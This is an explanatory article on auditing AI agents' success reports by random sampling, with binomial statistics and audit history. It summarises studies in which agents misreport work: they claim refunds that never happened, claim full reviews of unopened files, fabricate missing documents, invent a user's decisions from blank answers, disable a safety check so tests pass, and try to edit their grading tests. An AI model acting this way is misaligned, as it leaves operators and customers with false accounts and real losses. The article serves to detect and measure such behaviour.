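# Catching false success claims from AI agents by checking a random sample

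## False completion claims and what a random check can show

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as looking up a booking, editing a file or issuing a payment, and then report what they did. Some of these reports are false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund, while the airline's database has no record of it. A company with thousands of such reports a month cannot feasibly check them all. Manufacturers and accountants long ago faced the same problem with parts and ledgers, and learned to check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest from it.

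### Completion claims, false completions and overclaims

A completion claim is an agent's report that a task is done. It is a false completion if the task fails its stated criteria, whatever the agent intended. The definition leaves out intent because an operator can look up whether the money moved, and the customer is short $686 whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, also leaves out intent when it counts improper payments. A payment is improper if it breaks the programme's requirements, and CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, warns that the resulting figure is "not a measure of fraud".

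An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. This criterion comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which gives the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. Overclaims and false completions overlap, but either can occur alone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user had reported missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. But the code discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment, and the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. This was a false completion but not an overclaim, because the agent had made the edit. Conversely, suppose an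 agent skips ten files in a security review and claims to have read them all, but still lists every real flaw. It has overclaimed, but the task is complete if the criteria mention only the flaws.

The false-completion rate is the number of false completions divided by the number of completion claims. Some published figures are false completions divided by failures instead, which gives much larger numbers. For example, the 616 false successes in Advani's customer-service data are 36% of the failed runs and 6% of all runs.

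A false completion claim gives no sign that the task failed, unlike a crash, which leaves an error message, or a refusal, which hands the problem back to somebody. For example, a refund ticket may be closed while the customer waits for money that nobody has sent. Yang and colleagues point out that in software work, the agent's report is often the main account anyone reads. An agent that resumes the job in a later session may also build on the false claim. When users challenged a claim and the agent backed down, resolving the matter took 4.3 further user turns on average and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only cases that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to the effects of unnoticed ones.

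### Three uses of checking

An operator might check claims to catch individual failures, to measure how common failures are, or to change the behaviour of whoever makes the claims. A programme that does one of these well can be nearly useless for another.

Medicare gives the first two jobs to different bodies. According to MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on the programme, some contractors investigate suspicious claims and others carry out targeted audits, while a separate testing programme measures the rate of improper payment. For 2025 that programme reviewed 37,651 claims. From these, CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) estimates that 6.55% of $439.9 billion in payments was improper, with a confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. The IRS, the US tax authority, likewise measures compliance from a statistically valid sample through its National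 Research Program.

Checks change behaviour through their consequences. A supplier who pays for every rejected delivery has a reason to improve. With AI agents, the effect is less direct. The operator can rewrite the instructions or switch to another model, and a developer can use the results of checks in training.

### An illustrative deployment

Consider a company whose agents make 12,000 completion claims a month. The figures are invented, and a check on any one claim costs $15.

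| Type of task | Claims a month | Loss from each undetected false completion |
|---|---|---|
| Record updates | 9,000 | $20 |
| Refunds | 2,500 | $200 |
| Data migrations (moving a customer's data between systems) | 500 | $5,000 |

Checking every claim would cost $180,000 a month. Suppose that 4% of claims in each group are false, that a check never errs, and that catching a false completion averts the whole loss. Then 480 claims a month are false. If nobody checked anything, the company would lose $7,200 on record updates, $20,000 on refunds and $100,000 on migrations, for a total of $127,200, which is less than the cost of checking every claim.

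If the company spends $9,000 to check a random 600 claims, or 5% of them, the sample will contain on average 24 of the 480 false completions and miss the other 456. Catching those 24 prevents about $6,360 in losses, which is less than the checks cost, so the checks aren't worth the money as a way of catching failures.

A random check is a fairly good way to measure how many completion claims are false. If the company checks one claim in 20 and finds that 24 of 600 are false, it can estimate a rate of 4% and a monthly total of 480. Auditors scale up their findings in the same way. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard on audit sampling, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement, and projects $60,000 for the whole.

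### Random samples and the binomial model

The projection depends on how the company picks the 600. In a simple random sample, a random number generator picks the claims, and every claim has the same chance of selection. People are bad at picking randomly. Bowles (1951), in *Minimum Standards for Testing and Sampling Procedures*, complained of auditors who habitually chose April and August as their test months and almost never chose February. Some left coloured tick marks in the books year after year, so clerks could work out what the next audit would probably cover. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, criticises a similar habit, in which reviewers open whichever agent reports look important. The failure rate among those reports may be very different from the rate among the rest.

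With a random draw, the number of false completions in the sample behaves like the number of heads from a weighted coin. If a share p of all claims is false and a reviewer checks n of them, the binomial model gives the probability of finding exactly k false ones:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two terms give the probability of one particular sequence of k false and n − k true claims, and the fraction in front counts the possible sequences. The average count is np, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). For 600 checks and a true rate of 4%, the average is 24 and the standard deviation is 4.8. About 95 samples in 100 will contain between 15 and 33 false completions, or 2.5% to 5.5% of the claims checked. The company can therefore easily tell a month at 4% from a month at 10%, but it can't reliably tell 4% from 5%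 with one sample of this size.

The formula assumes that the same claim can be drawn twice, as Bowles thought it should. A reviewer who never checks a claim twice gets a slightly more precise estimate, but the difference is tiny at a 5% sampling rate.

The model does not require agents to fail independently. If a software fault spoiled 80 refunds in one afternoon, the random draw would still give each of the month's claims an equal chance of being checked. The sample alone cannot support a forecast for next month, when the fault may be gone or may have spread.

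The formula doesn't use the total number of claims, which many people find hard to accept. When Bowles told a colleague that a clean sample of 77 items could be enough to accept a set of 100 million, the colleague was incredulous. Bowles asked him what percentage of the Pacific Ocean he sampled when he tested the water with his toe. If 3% of the items were wrong, the chance that all 77 sampled items would be correct is 0.97^77, or just under 10%. But the ocean comparison can obscure how many errors a large set may contain. If 2% of the items were wrong, there would be two million errors, and a sample of 77 would miss all of them about one time in five.

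The company does not know p and has to estimate it from the count. Suppose again that 24 of the 600 claims are false. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is roughly 2.6% to 5.9%, or about 310 to 710 false completions among the 12,000 claims. The 95% describes the method. If a company calculates its interval this way every month, the interval will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over the long run. Often the company only needs to know how high the rate could be, and it can then use an upper bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence.

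An overall rate can also hide failures in the group where they matter most. A simple random sample of 600 will include only about 25 data migrations. At a 4% failure rate, there is about a 36% chance that all 25 are sound. In more than a third of months, then, the company would see no failed migrations in its sample, even though 20 had failed and cost it $100,000.

Confidence intervals account only for chance differences between the sample and the whole, which auditors call sampling risk. The PCAOB separates this from nonsampling risk, where the auditor uses the wrong procedure or examines a bad document and fails to recognise it. A larger sample does not reduce nonsampling risk. For instance, an auditor who confirms the debts in a company's books will never find the debts that nobody recorded. Checks on completion claims also miss tasks that an agent dropped without reporting anything.

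### Where the methods come from

Acceptance sampling began in the American telephone industry. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Western Electric and then at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how many items an inspector had to examine in a large delivery. He and Harry Romig had tables ready by 1927, according to *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, part of a textbook on quality control. Dodge and Romig (1941) published four sets of tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* and credited them with important savings in inspection and production at the Bell System. The Second World War then spread the method. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets, which an army can't all test-fire without having none left to ship, though if it tests none it may discover the duds in battle. In 1942 the US Army's Ordnance Department adopted tables built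 for a continuing stream of deliveries. If a supplier's quality slipped, its deliveries were automatically inspected more strictly, and it bore the cost of the rejected lots. The successor to these tables, Military Standard 105, went through five versions between 1950 and 1989, by the dates in Quality Magazine, and civilian standards have since replaced it.

Accountants had long tested only part of the books, mostly chosen by judgement. The *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* lists a 1933 article by Lewis Carman, "The Efficacy of Tests", as the first in accounting to calculate sampling risk from a probability model. The wartime work on munitions further advanced the idea and produced the method that Bowles recommended in 1951. Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, attribute the profession's interest to dissatisfaction with traditional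 samples and to the success of statistical ones in industry. Accountants also worried that a traditional sample might not survive a statistician's challenge in court. In 1962 the firm Haskins & Sells adopted a plan by Kenneth Stringer, whose work Tucker (1994) recounts. Under that plan, an item's chance of selection rises in proportion to its size in dollars.

Acceptance sampling and auditing use samples for somewhat different purposes. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Auditors project the errors they find onto the whole account and compare the total with what they can tolerate. Someone running AI agents needs to do both, because they have to decide whether to release or hold this week's batch of refunds and also keep the month's losses within a budget. Researchers have begun to apply the older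 work to AI. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines how much support a passed partial audit gives an AI-generated document as the document grows and the inspection budget stays fixed.

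## How often agents report success falsely

To plan a sample, an operator needs a first guess at the false-completion rate, because a sample that would contain many failures at a rate of 10% may contain none at 0.5%. Published figures range from under 1% to over 90%. Researchers have counted different things and divided them by different totals, so most of the figures need converting before an operator can use them.

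### Customer-service agents

Advani's figures are the easiest to convert. Advani collected 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a standard set of test tasks in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents ran on eight models from around the end of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent said.

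Advani sorted the agents' 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. The agent claimed to have done the task in 616 of them, and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753. The message was ambiguous in the other 361. Advani also labeled 200 of the clear cases by hand, and 91.5% of those labels matched the automatic ones.

Advani reports the 616 false claims as a share of failed runs, not of all success claims. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, there were 8,146 + 616 = 8,762 such claims, and 7% of them were false.

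| Type of task | Successful runs | Failed runs | False successes | Share of failures | False-completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 8,146 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 7% |

The assumption about successful runs has little effect on the conversion. If a tenth of them ended without a claim, the overall rate would be 7.8%. The ambiguous messages matter more, because counting all 361 as false claims would raise the rate to 10.7%.

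The same conversion works for any agent. Let f be the share of tasks that the agent fails, and h the share of those failures that it reports as successes. If it always claims success when it succeeds, then:

false-completion rate = fh / (1 − f + fh)

In Advani's data, f is 17.5% and h is 35.6%. With the same h, an agent that fails 10% of its tasks has a false-completion rate of 3.8%, and one that fails 60% has a rate of 35%. Harder work therefore produces more false claims even if the agent is just as honest about its failures. That honesty also varied widely between models, with h at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

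In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, agents admitted 79% of their failures. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because just one set of tasks allowed such a check, it had 15 false successes, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

Advani then repeated the exercise on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle email, payments and shopping by calling the apps' software directly. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents marked 1,425, or 75.8%, as successes. This is a value of h. It can't be turned into a false-completion rate because the sample contains no successful runs. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are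 also old. Advani left out two agent designs that marked every finished task as a success. For such agents, h is 100% and the false-completion rate equals the failure rate.

### Reviews that agents leave unfinished

Smyth and colleagues studied what agents report when a task is long and tedious but feasible, whereas a customer-service agent may fail because the task is beyond it. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service or vet a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the amount of text the model can process at once, and the record of the run shows which ones the agent opened. The team ran 12 models, mostly 20 times on each of five tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

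In 774 of these runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened, where a file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774, didn't mention the unopened files in 213, and admitted the review was incomplete in 152. Counting the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

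This rate, too, is a share of incomplete work. If every agent that opened all the files said it had, agents explicitly claimed a complete review 775 times, and 53% of those claims were false. If not mentioning a gap also counts as a claim, the figure is 63%.

These rates measure overclaiming, and whether the task itself failed depends on its criteria. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects they should have found, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file, so the overclaims concealed real gaps in the work. But if success meant finding every planted defect, many of the agents that truthfully reported opening every file would also have made false completion claims.

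Many companies have a main agent hand parts of a large job to other agents, called subagents. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate in some runs and prohibited it in others. Agents were more likely to open every file when they had to delegate, but their reports of incomplete work were no more honest. When a delegated review fell short, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

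An operator shouldn't apply these rates to refunds, because Smyth and colleagues built large sets of files partly to bring out the behaviour, which simpler sets didn't do reliably.

### Coding agents in everyday use

A weakness of benchmarks is that somebody chose the tasks. Three studies from 2026 instead use developers' own sessions with coding agents. All three draw at least partly on *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

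Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such complaints, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own work. That comes to about 18 misreports per 100 sessions, but one session can contain several, and the count excludes false reports that developers didn't notice.

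In the same study, misreporting made up a rising share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. But the total number of complaints per user message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more common, although the study is sometimes cited as evidence that they have. The rise in share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line.

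Yang and colleagues avoided relying on complaints by drawing sessions at random and checking one report from each against the agent's record. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 42%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This is the best-designed sample of the three, but the 37% includes errors other than false claims of completion. One agent, for example, created four to-do files, and its only error was reporting that the total had gone from 6 to 14 instead of from 6 to 10.

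Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then retracted, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Multiplying 37% by 69% wouldn't give a valid false-completion rate, because users probably challenge a broken feature more readily than a miscounted list, and one report can contain several kinds of false claim.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge about 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The model flagged sessions for "overselling", meaning that the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported. It flagged 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. The overselling was severe, meaning that it was blatant or had serious consequences, in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions respectively. In one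 case not rated severe, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

Model judges can be wrong, and Advani found them poor at spotting false success in customer service. But the same judge rated both collections with the same instructions, so differences in definition can't explain why one rate is six times the other. The users, tasks and models differed, and Transluce cannot separate their effects. The sixfold difference is perhaps the most useful result of the three studies for operators, because it shows that a rate from someone else's coding sessions may be a poor guide to the rate in their own.

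### Broken tools and developers' own tests

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked, for example because the file reader was broken. On average, the agents answered without mentioning the broken file reader in 62.5% of cases, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and saved it in 45% of cases. These are again values of h, since every task was bound to fail. The models are now more than a year old.

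Developers have started to test for the same behaviour and report the results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour found in coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports figures from Anthropic's June 2026 card for one test in which a model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5 4.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 3.7% of the time.

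That large improvement doesn't carry over to every kind of report. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%. This is probably because in Anthropic's test the model has to describe failures that appear in the session, whereas in OverclaimBench no tool breaks and no test fails, so the agent has to keep track of what it skipped and volunteer it.

Newer models aren't always more honest. According to the *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the June card also describes internal sessions in which Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An operator who switches models should therefore treat the old false-completion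 rate as out of date.

### Choosing a first guess

For the company with 12,000 claims a month, refunds look most like the airline and retail tasks. At a rate of 12%, the company would have 300 false refund claims a month and lose $60,000. At the assumed 4%, it would have 100 false claims and lose $20,000, and at the telecom rate of 0.4%, it would have 10 and lose $2,000. The published evidence can't narrow this range much, but it suggests that 4% is a reasonable place to start, since an agent would reach about that rate if it failed a tenth of its tasks and claimed success in just over a third of those failures.

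The company can improve the guess before it checks any live claims by running its agents on a few hundred past tasks whose correct outcomes it knows. This gives the company its own values of f and h. The past tasks need to be a fair mix, because a test set full of difficult cases will inflate f, just as difficult cases raise the figures in OverclaimBench.

The rate of false success reports is harder to estimate for data migrations. They are long jobs with many parts, and an agent can skip some of them without any error appearing, so they are more like the file reviews than the refunds. No study here measures a task similar enough to supply a rate. With $5,000 at stake on each migration, it would be sensible to start with a pessimistic guess and correct it using the first sample.

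### Error and misrepresentation

A false completion claim may be an honest error, where the agent had some basis for the claim but drew the wrong conclusion. It may also be a misrepresentation, where the agent had no basis for the claim or had evidence against it. Either one costs the customer $686, but they need different remedies.

Yang and colleagues describe several apparent errors. One agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had delivered the changes to the wrong repository (the store of a project's code). In cases like these, the agent did real work and ran checks, but the checks didn't establish what it claimed.

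An agent can also make a false report because it gets no signal that a step has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. One extra sentence in the instructions, naming a failure state that the agent could report, cut the rate about tenfold. None of the nine production prompts that the researchers audited included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

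Better error reporting from tools does not always prevent false claims. In tests by Guo and colleagues, broken tools returned error messages, and the agents often concealed the failure anyway. When the agents were told not to guess and to report problems, the share of failures that three models hid fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. The models were older, which may partly explain why these results are less encouraging than the previous ones. Guo and colleagues also suspect that agents treat an error message on a single step as a minor glitch and carry on.

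The researchers found another cause that operators can address. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Companies like fixed formats because other software can read them, but a format with no option for "could not complete" pushes the agent towards a false answer.

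The case for misrepresentation is based on records showing that the agent had seen evidence against its claim. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the agent gave a specific dose for a drug after the log showed that it had found none. Transluce describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about a project, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent wrote down a dozen decisions as the user's own and saved them for other agents to follow. It is hard to call this a misreading, because the answers were blank.

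*DecepEval* (2026) finds that in all three of its types of task, agents deceive more when their instructions push them to report success than when the instructions are neutral. In one case, the instructions warned that the agent would be penalized immediately in the evaluation if it honestly reported that the code was unmodified. The agent still understood the defect, but overstated how much of the work it had completed.

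Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for why agents falsely report success even when nobody is pressing them. Both concern training, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score. One is that graders can't always tell finished work from a convincing report of it. A report that admits a gap may then score worse than one that hides it, so the model learns to hide gaps. The other is that the training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish whenever it said it had. Training therefore gave it no reason to prefer doing the work over claiming to have done it when the work became tedious.

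Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. OpenAI's experience with its earlier model o3 gives some support to the idea that graders cause the false claims. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the fix didn't carry over to this kind of task, or graders are only part of the cause.

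Operators will often not be able to tell which kind of false claim they have found. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the session log in about 48% of the cases where an agent had misreported its work.

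## Defining completion, choosing the check and drawing the sample

The operator has to define completion for each type of task before anyone can count false completions. It should do this before the agents start work, because a reviewer who sets the standard after seeing the result can easily adjust it to match.

### Writing the criteria

For most business tasks, the criteria are facts about records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes 507 test tasks in areas such as retail, travel and insurance, counts a task as successful if the agent updates the right records without side effects. Side effects matter because an agent that refunds one order and cancels another by mistake would satisfy a criterion that covered only the refund. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, say the criteria must also accept every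 state that a successful agent could leave behind. If customers may choose to be refunded to their card or in store credit, a check of card payments alone will fail an agent that correctly issued store credit.

The operator also has to decide whether it matters how the agent got the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Advani, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of the customer-service runs a benchmark had scored as successes involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. If the company wants agents to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, the completion criteria must include that step. Otherwise a refund to an impostor will count as complete.

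Long tasks need a rule for partial results. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work that spans several applications, and scores both individual checkpoints and the whole task. Agents passed 23% to 44% of the checkpoints but completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. One agent earned 80% of the checkpoint score on an expense claim but failed the task because it entered one wrong date. Much of this gap arises because a single wrong step can fail the whole task. An agent that gets each of 15 independent steps right 90% of the time will complete the whole task only 21% of the time.

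To calculate a false-completion rate, the operator needs a yes or no for each claim. The simplest rule is to count a claim as true only if the work meets every criterion. The reviewer can still record which criteria failed, since a wrong date is easier to fix than a missing payment. If an agent reports finishing nine of ten steps and those nine are done, its claim is true even though the task is incomplete.

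Some instructions are ambiguous. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a procedure for AI-generated research that also suits business tasks. They freeze the list of claims before any check runs, so that nobody can replace a claim with an easier one. If a claim might be true on one reading and false on another, they check each reading separately, and they allow a verdict of "undecided". They settle other ambiguities by a default rule published in advance. Because the rule doesn't depend on the result, it can't favour the easier reading. The company could likewise decide in advance that "refund the order" includes the delivery charge.

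### Choosing a check

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it misses | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the resulting state | The records match the criteria | How the agent got there and what it told the customer | Getting access to the records and writing the query |
| Run independent tests | The work behaves correctly in the cases tested | Untested cases and poor quality | Writing and maintaining the tests |
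| Repeat the work | A second attempt gives the same result | Mistakes common to both attempts | Doing the task again |
| Read the transcript | What the agent did and said, and in what order | Effects outside the transcript | The length of the transcript |
| Ask a person | Somebody who knows the work accepts it | Whatever that person can't see or doesn't look at | Skilled time |

Inspecting the state is usually the best check for refunds and record updates, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports, as long as the agent can't write the record being inspected. If the agent marks a ticket "refunded", that is just the completion claim again, so the reviewer has to look at the payment processor's record.

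Zhu and colleagues found another weakness when they tested an agent that did nothing on tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks required the agent to refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database was correct if the agent did nothing. An operator can prevent this by also requiring evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer no.

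The final state also can't show what an agent did along the way. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 voice agents on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank. Agents sometimes refused to act for a caller who had failed the identity check, but told the caller which detail was wrong. This would help a fraudster try again, and the database doesn't record it.

A transcript of the conversation alone can't show whether the agent did what it said, since "your card is frozen" reads the same whether or not the card is frozen. Advani found that language models reading transcripts tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. Meyer and colleagues therefore gave their model judge the conversation along with the agent's tool calls and the data the tools returned. Among 1,290 failed criteria, they found at least 27 cases where the agent claimed something that this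 record contradicted or didn't support. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the record contained one order and no cancellation.

Tests suit work that has to function, such as code or a data migration, but someone other than the agent should write them. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own test passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent's own passing test was almost no evidence of success. The agents often tested the right features but expected the wrong results. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In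 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first behaviour that the agent got wrong.

Independent tests can also pass when the work hasn't been done. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a program's internal safety check fail when certain entries overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model disabled the safety check instead, and the tests passed. The duplicates were still there, so a claim to have fixed the bug would have been false. CAISI found such shortcuts in 5 of the 498 tasks that o4-mini attempted and none for four other models, although its search may have missed some.

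Tests are also weaker evidence if the agent can read them. In one case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), the agent's workspace contained both the hidden tests and the correct solution. The agent copied the solution and used the tests to confirm it. The copied code was correct, but an agent with the same access could write code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

Other tests are too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a checking program, written by the model Qwen3.7 Plus, that passed the model's own tests but then rejected 4 of 9 correct results because it required a setting that users were allowed to leave out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. Before relying on a test, the operator should try it on several different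 correct results.

Repeating the work suits tasks such as calculations and file reviews, where there is often no record to look up and a second attempt does no harm. It doesn't suit refunds, because repeating one would pay the customer twice. Agreement between two attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because two agents that misread the instructions in the same way will reach the same wrong answer. Eigner and colleagues therefore make each checking tool start from the original claim, never from another tool's version of it.

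A person can judge things that nobody wrote into the criteria. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. They were so inconsistent that they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. They also rejected some of the agents' changes for poor style, so asking reviewers whether work is acceptable measures something different from asking whether it is done.

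Human review takes a lot of time, but better evidence can make it quicker. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Respondents were more willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a named person responsible for it. The company could similarly require its agents to attach a payment reference whenever they claim to have issued a refund, but the reviewer would still need to look it up.

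### Listing every claim

A random sample can only represent the list it comes from, so the operator needs a complete log of completion claims. The software that runs the agents should write this log, and the agents should not be able to edit it. In CAISI's evaluations, several models tried to change the tests that would grade their work. None succeeded, because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. An agent with access to the log might also delete entries while tidying up, without intending to hide anything.

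Each entry should contain the time, the task, the agent's exact words, the amount at stake, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The company also needs a rule for what counts as a claim, since a fifth of the failed runs in Advani's customer-service data ended with an ambiguous message. The simplest rule is to count closing a ticket as a completion claim, whatever the agent writes.

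Subagents make claims too, and the main agent may pass them on without checking. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents built each stage on their own earlier code, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, they never noticed the earlier error. An agent may be no better at noticing errors in a subagent's work. The log should record each subagent's claim separately and link it to the main agent's claim that relies on it, so that the reviewer can trace a false main claim back to where the error began.

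The company can find tasks that an agent dropped without reporting anything by comparing the list of assigned tasks with the log. Similarly, the PCAOB advises auditors who are looking for unrecorded sales to sample the shipping documents instead of the sales records. There may be many dropped tasks. Advani, for example, set aside 3,120 AppWorld runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Such tasks don't affect the false-completion rate, but they still need to be finished.

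### Sampling units and batches

The sampling unit is the item a reviewer draws and judges as a whole, and the choice of unit can greatly change the rate. Suppose each of the company's data migrations moves 40 tables, and a subagent reports on each table. If 1% of tables fail, independently of each other, then 33% of migrations contain at least one failed table. The company should sample whole migrations because it loses $5,000 for each one that fails.

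Judging the parts separately can also miss failures of the whole. In Wang and colleagues' study, 25.3% of the runs that passed the tests for the last stage failed when the researchers tested the complete feature. Parts of the same job tend to fail together. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and in 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Checking 40 tables from one migration therefore gives less information about the overall rate than checking one table from each of 40 migrations.

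A batch should contain similar work, so that a verdict on the batch applies to most of what is in it. A random sample of a mixed batch still gives a valid average, so the tianpan.co post overstates the problem when it says that mixing the output of different workflows "destroys the statistics". But the average may be useless. If 1% of the company's 9,000 record updates and 15% of its 2,500 refunds were false, the combined rate would be 4%. The company would then either hold back thousands of good updates or release 375 bad refunds. Auditors also divide items into similar groups, partly because this can reduce the sample they need. They project the errors in each group separately and then add the results.

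The company should therefore put record updates, refunds and migrations in separate batches. A week of refunds makes a batch of about 580 claims. The company should also start a new batch whenever it changes the model or its instructions, since either change can alter the false-completion rate. Very small batches require more checking overall, because each one needs its own sample.

### Why reviewing "what looks important" isn't enough

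Suppose a reviewer checks the 100 refunds that look most important and finds 10 false claims. The company still knows almost nothing about the other 2,400. Nearly all of them may be sound if the reviewer is good at spotting likely failures, but hundreds may be false if failures are concentrated in small, dull refunds. With a random sample, the company can estimate the total number of false claims because every claim had the same chance of selection. When a reviewer picks the claims, nobody knows those chances, and they may be zero for some types of claim. The tianpan.co post adds that a team that hand-picks claims may not notice if its failure rate doubles.

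Reviewers can still pick suspicious claims by hand to catch failures, but they must keep those results separate from the random sample. Under a similar PCAOB rule, items that an auditor decides to examine in full are not part of the population to be sampled.

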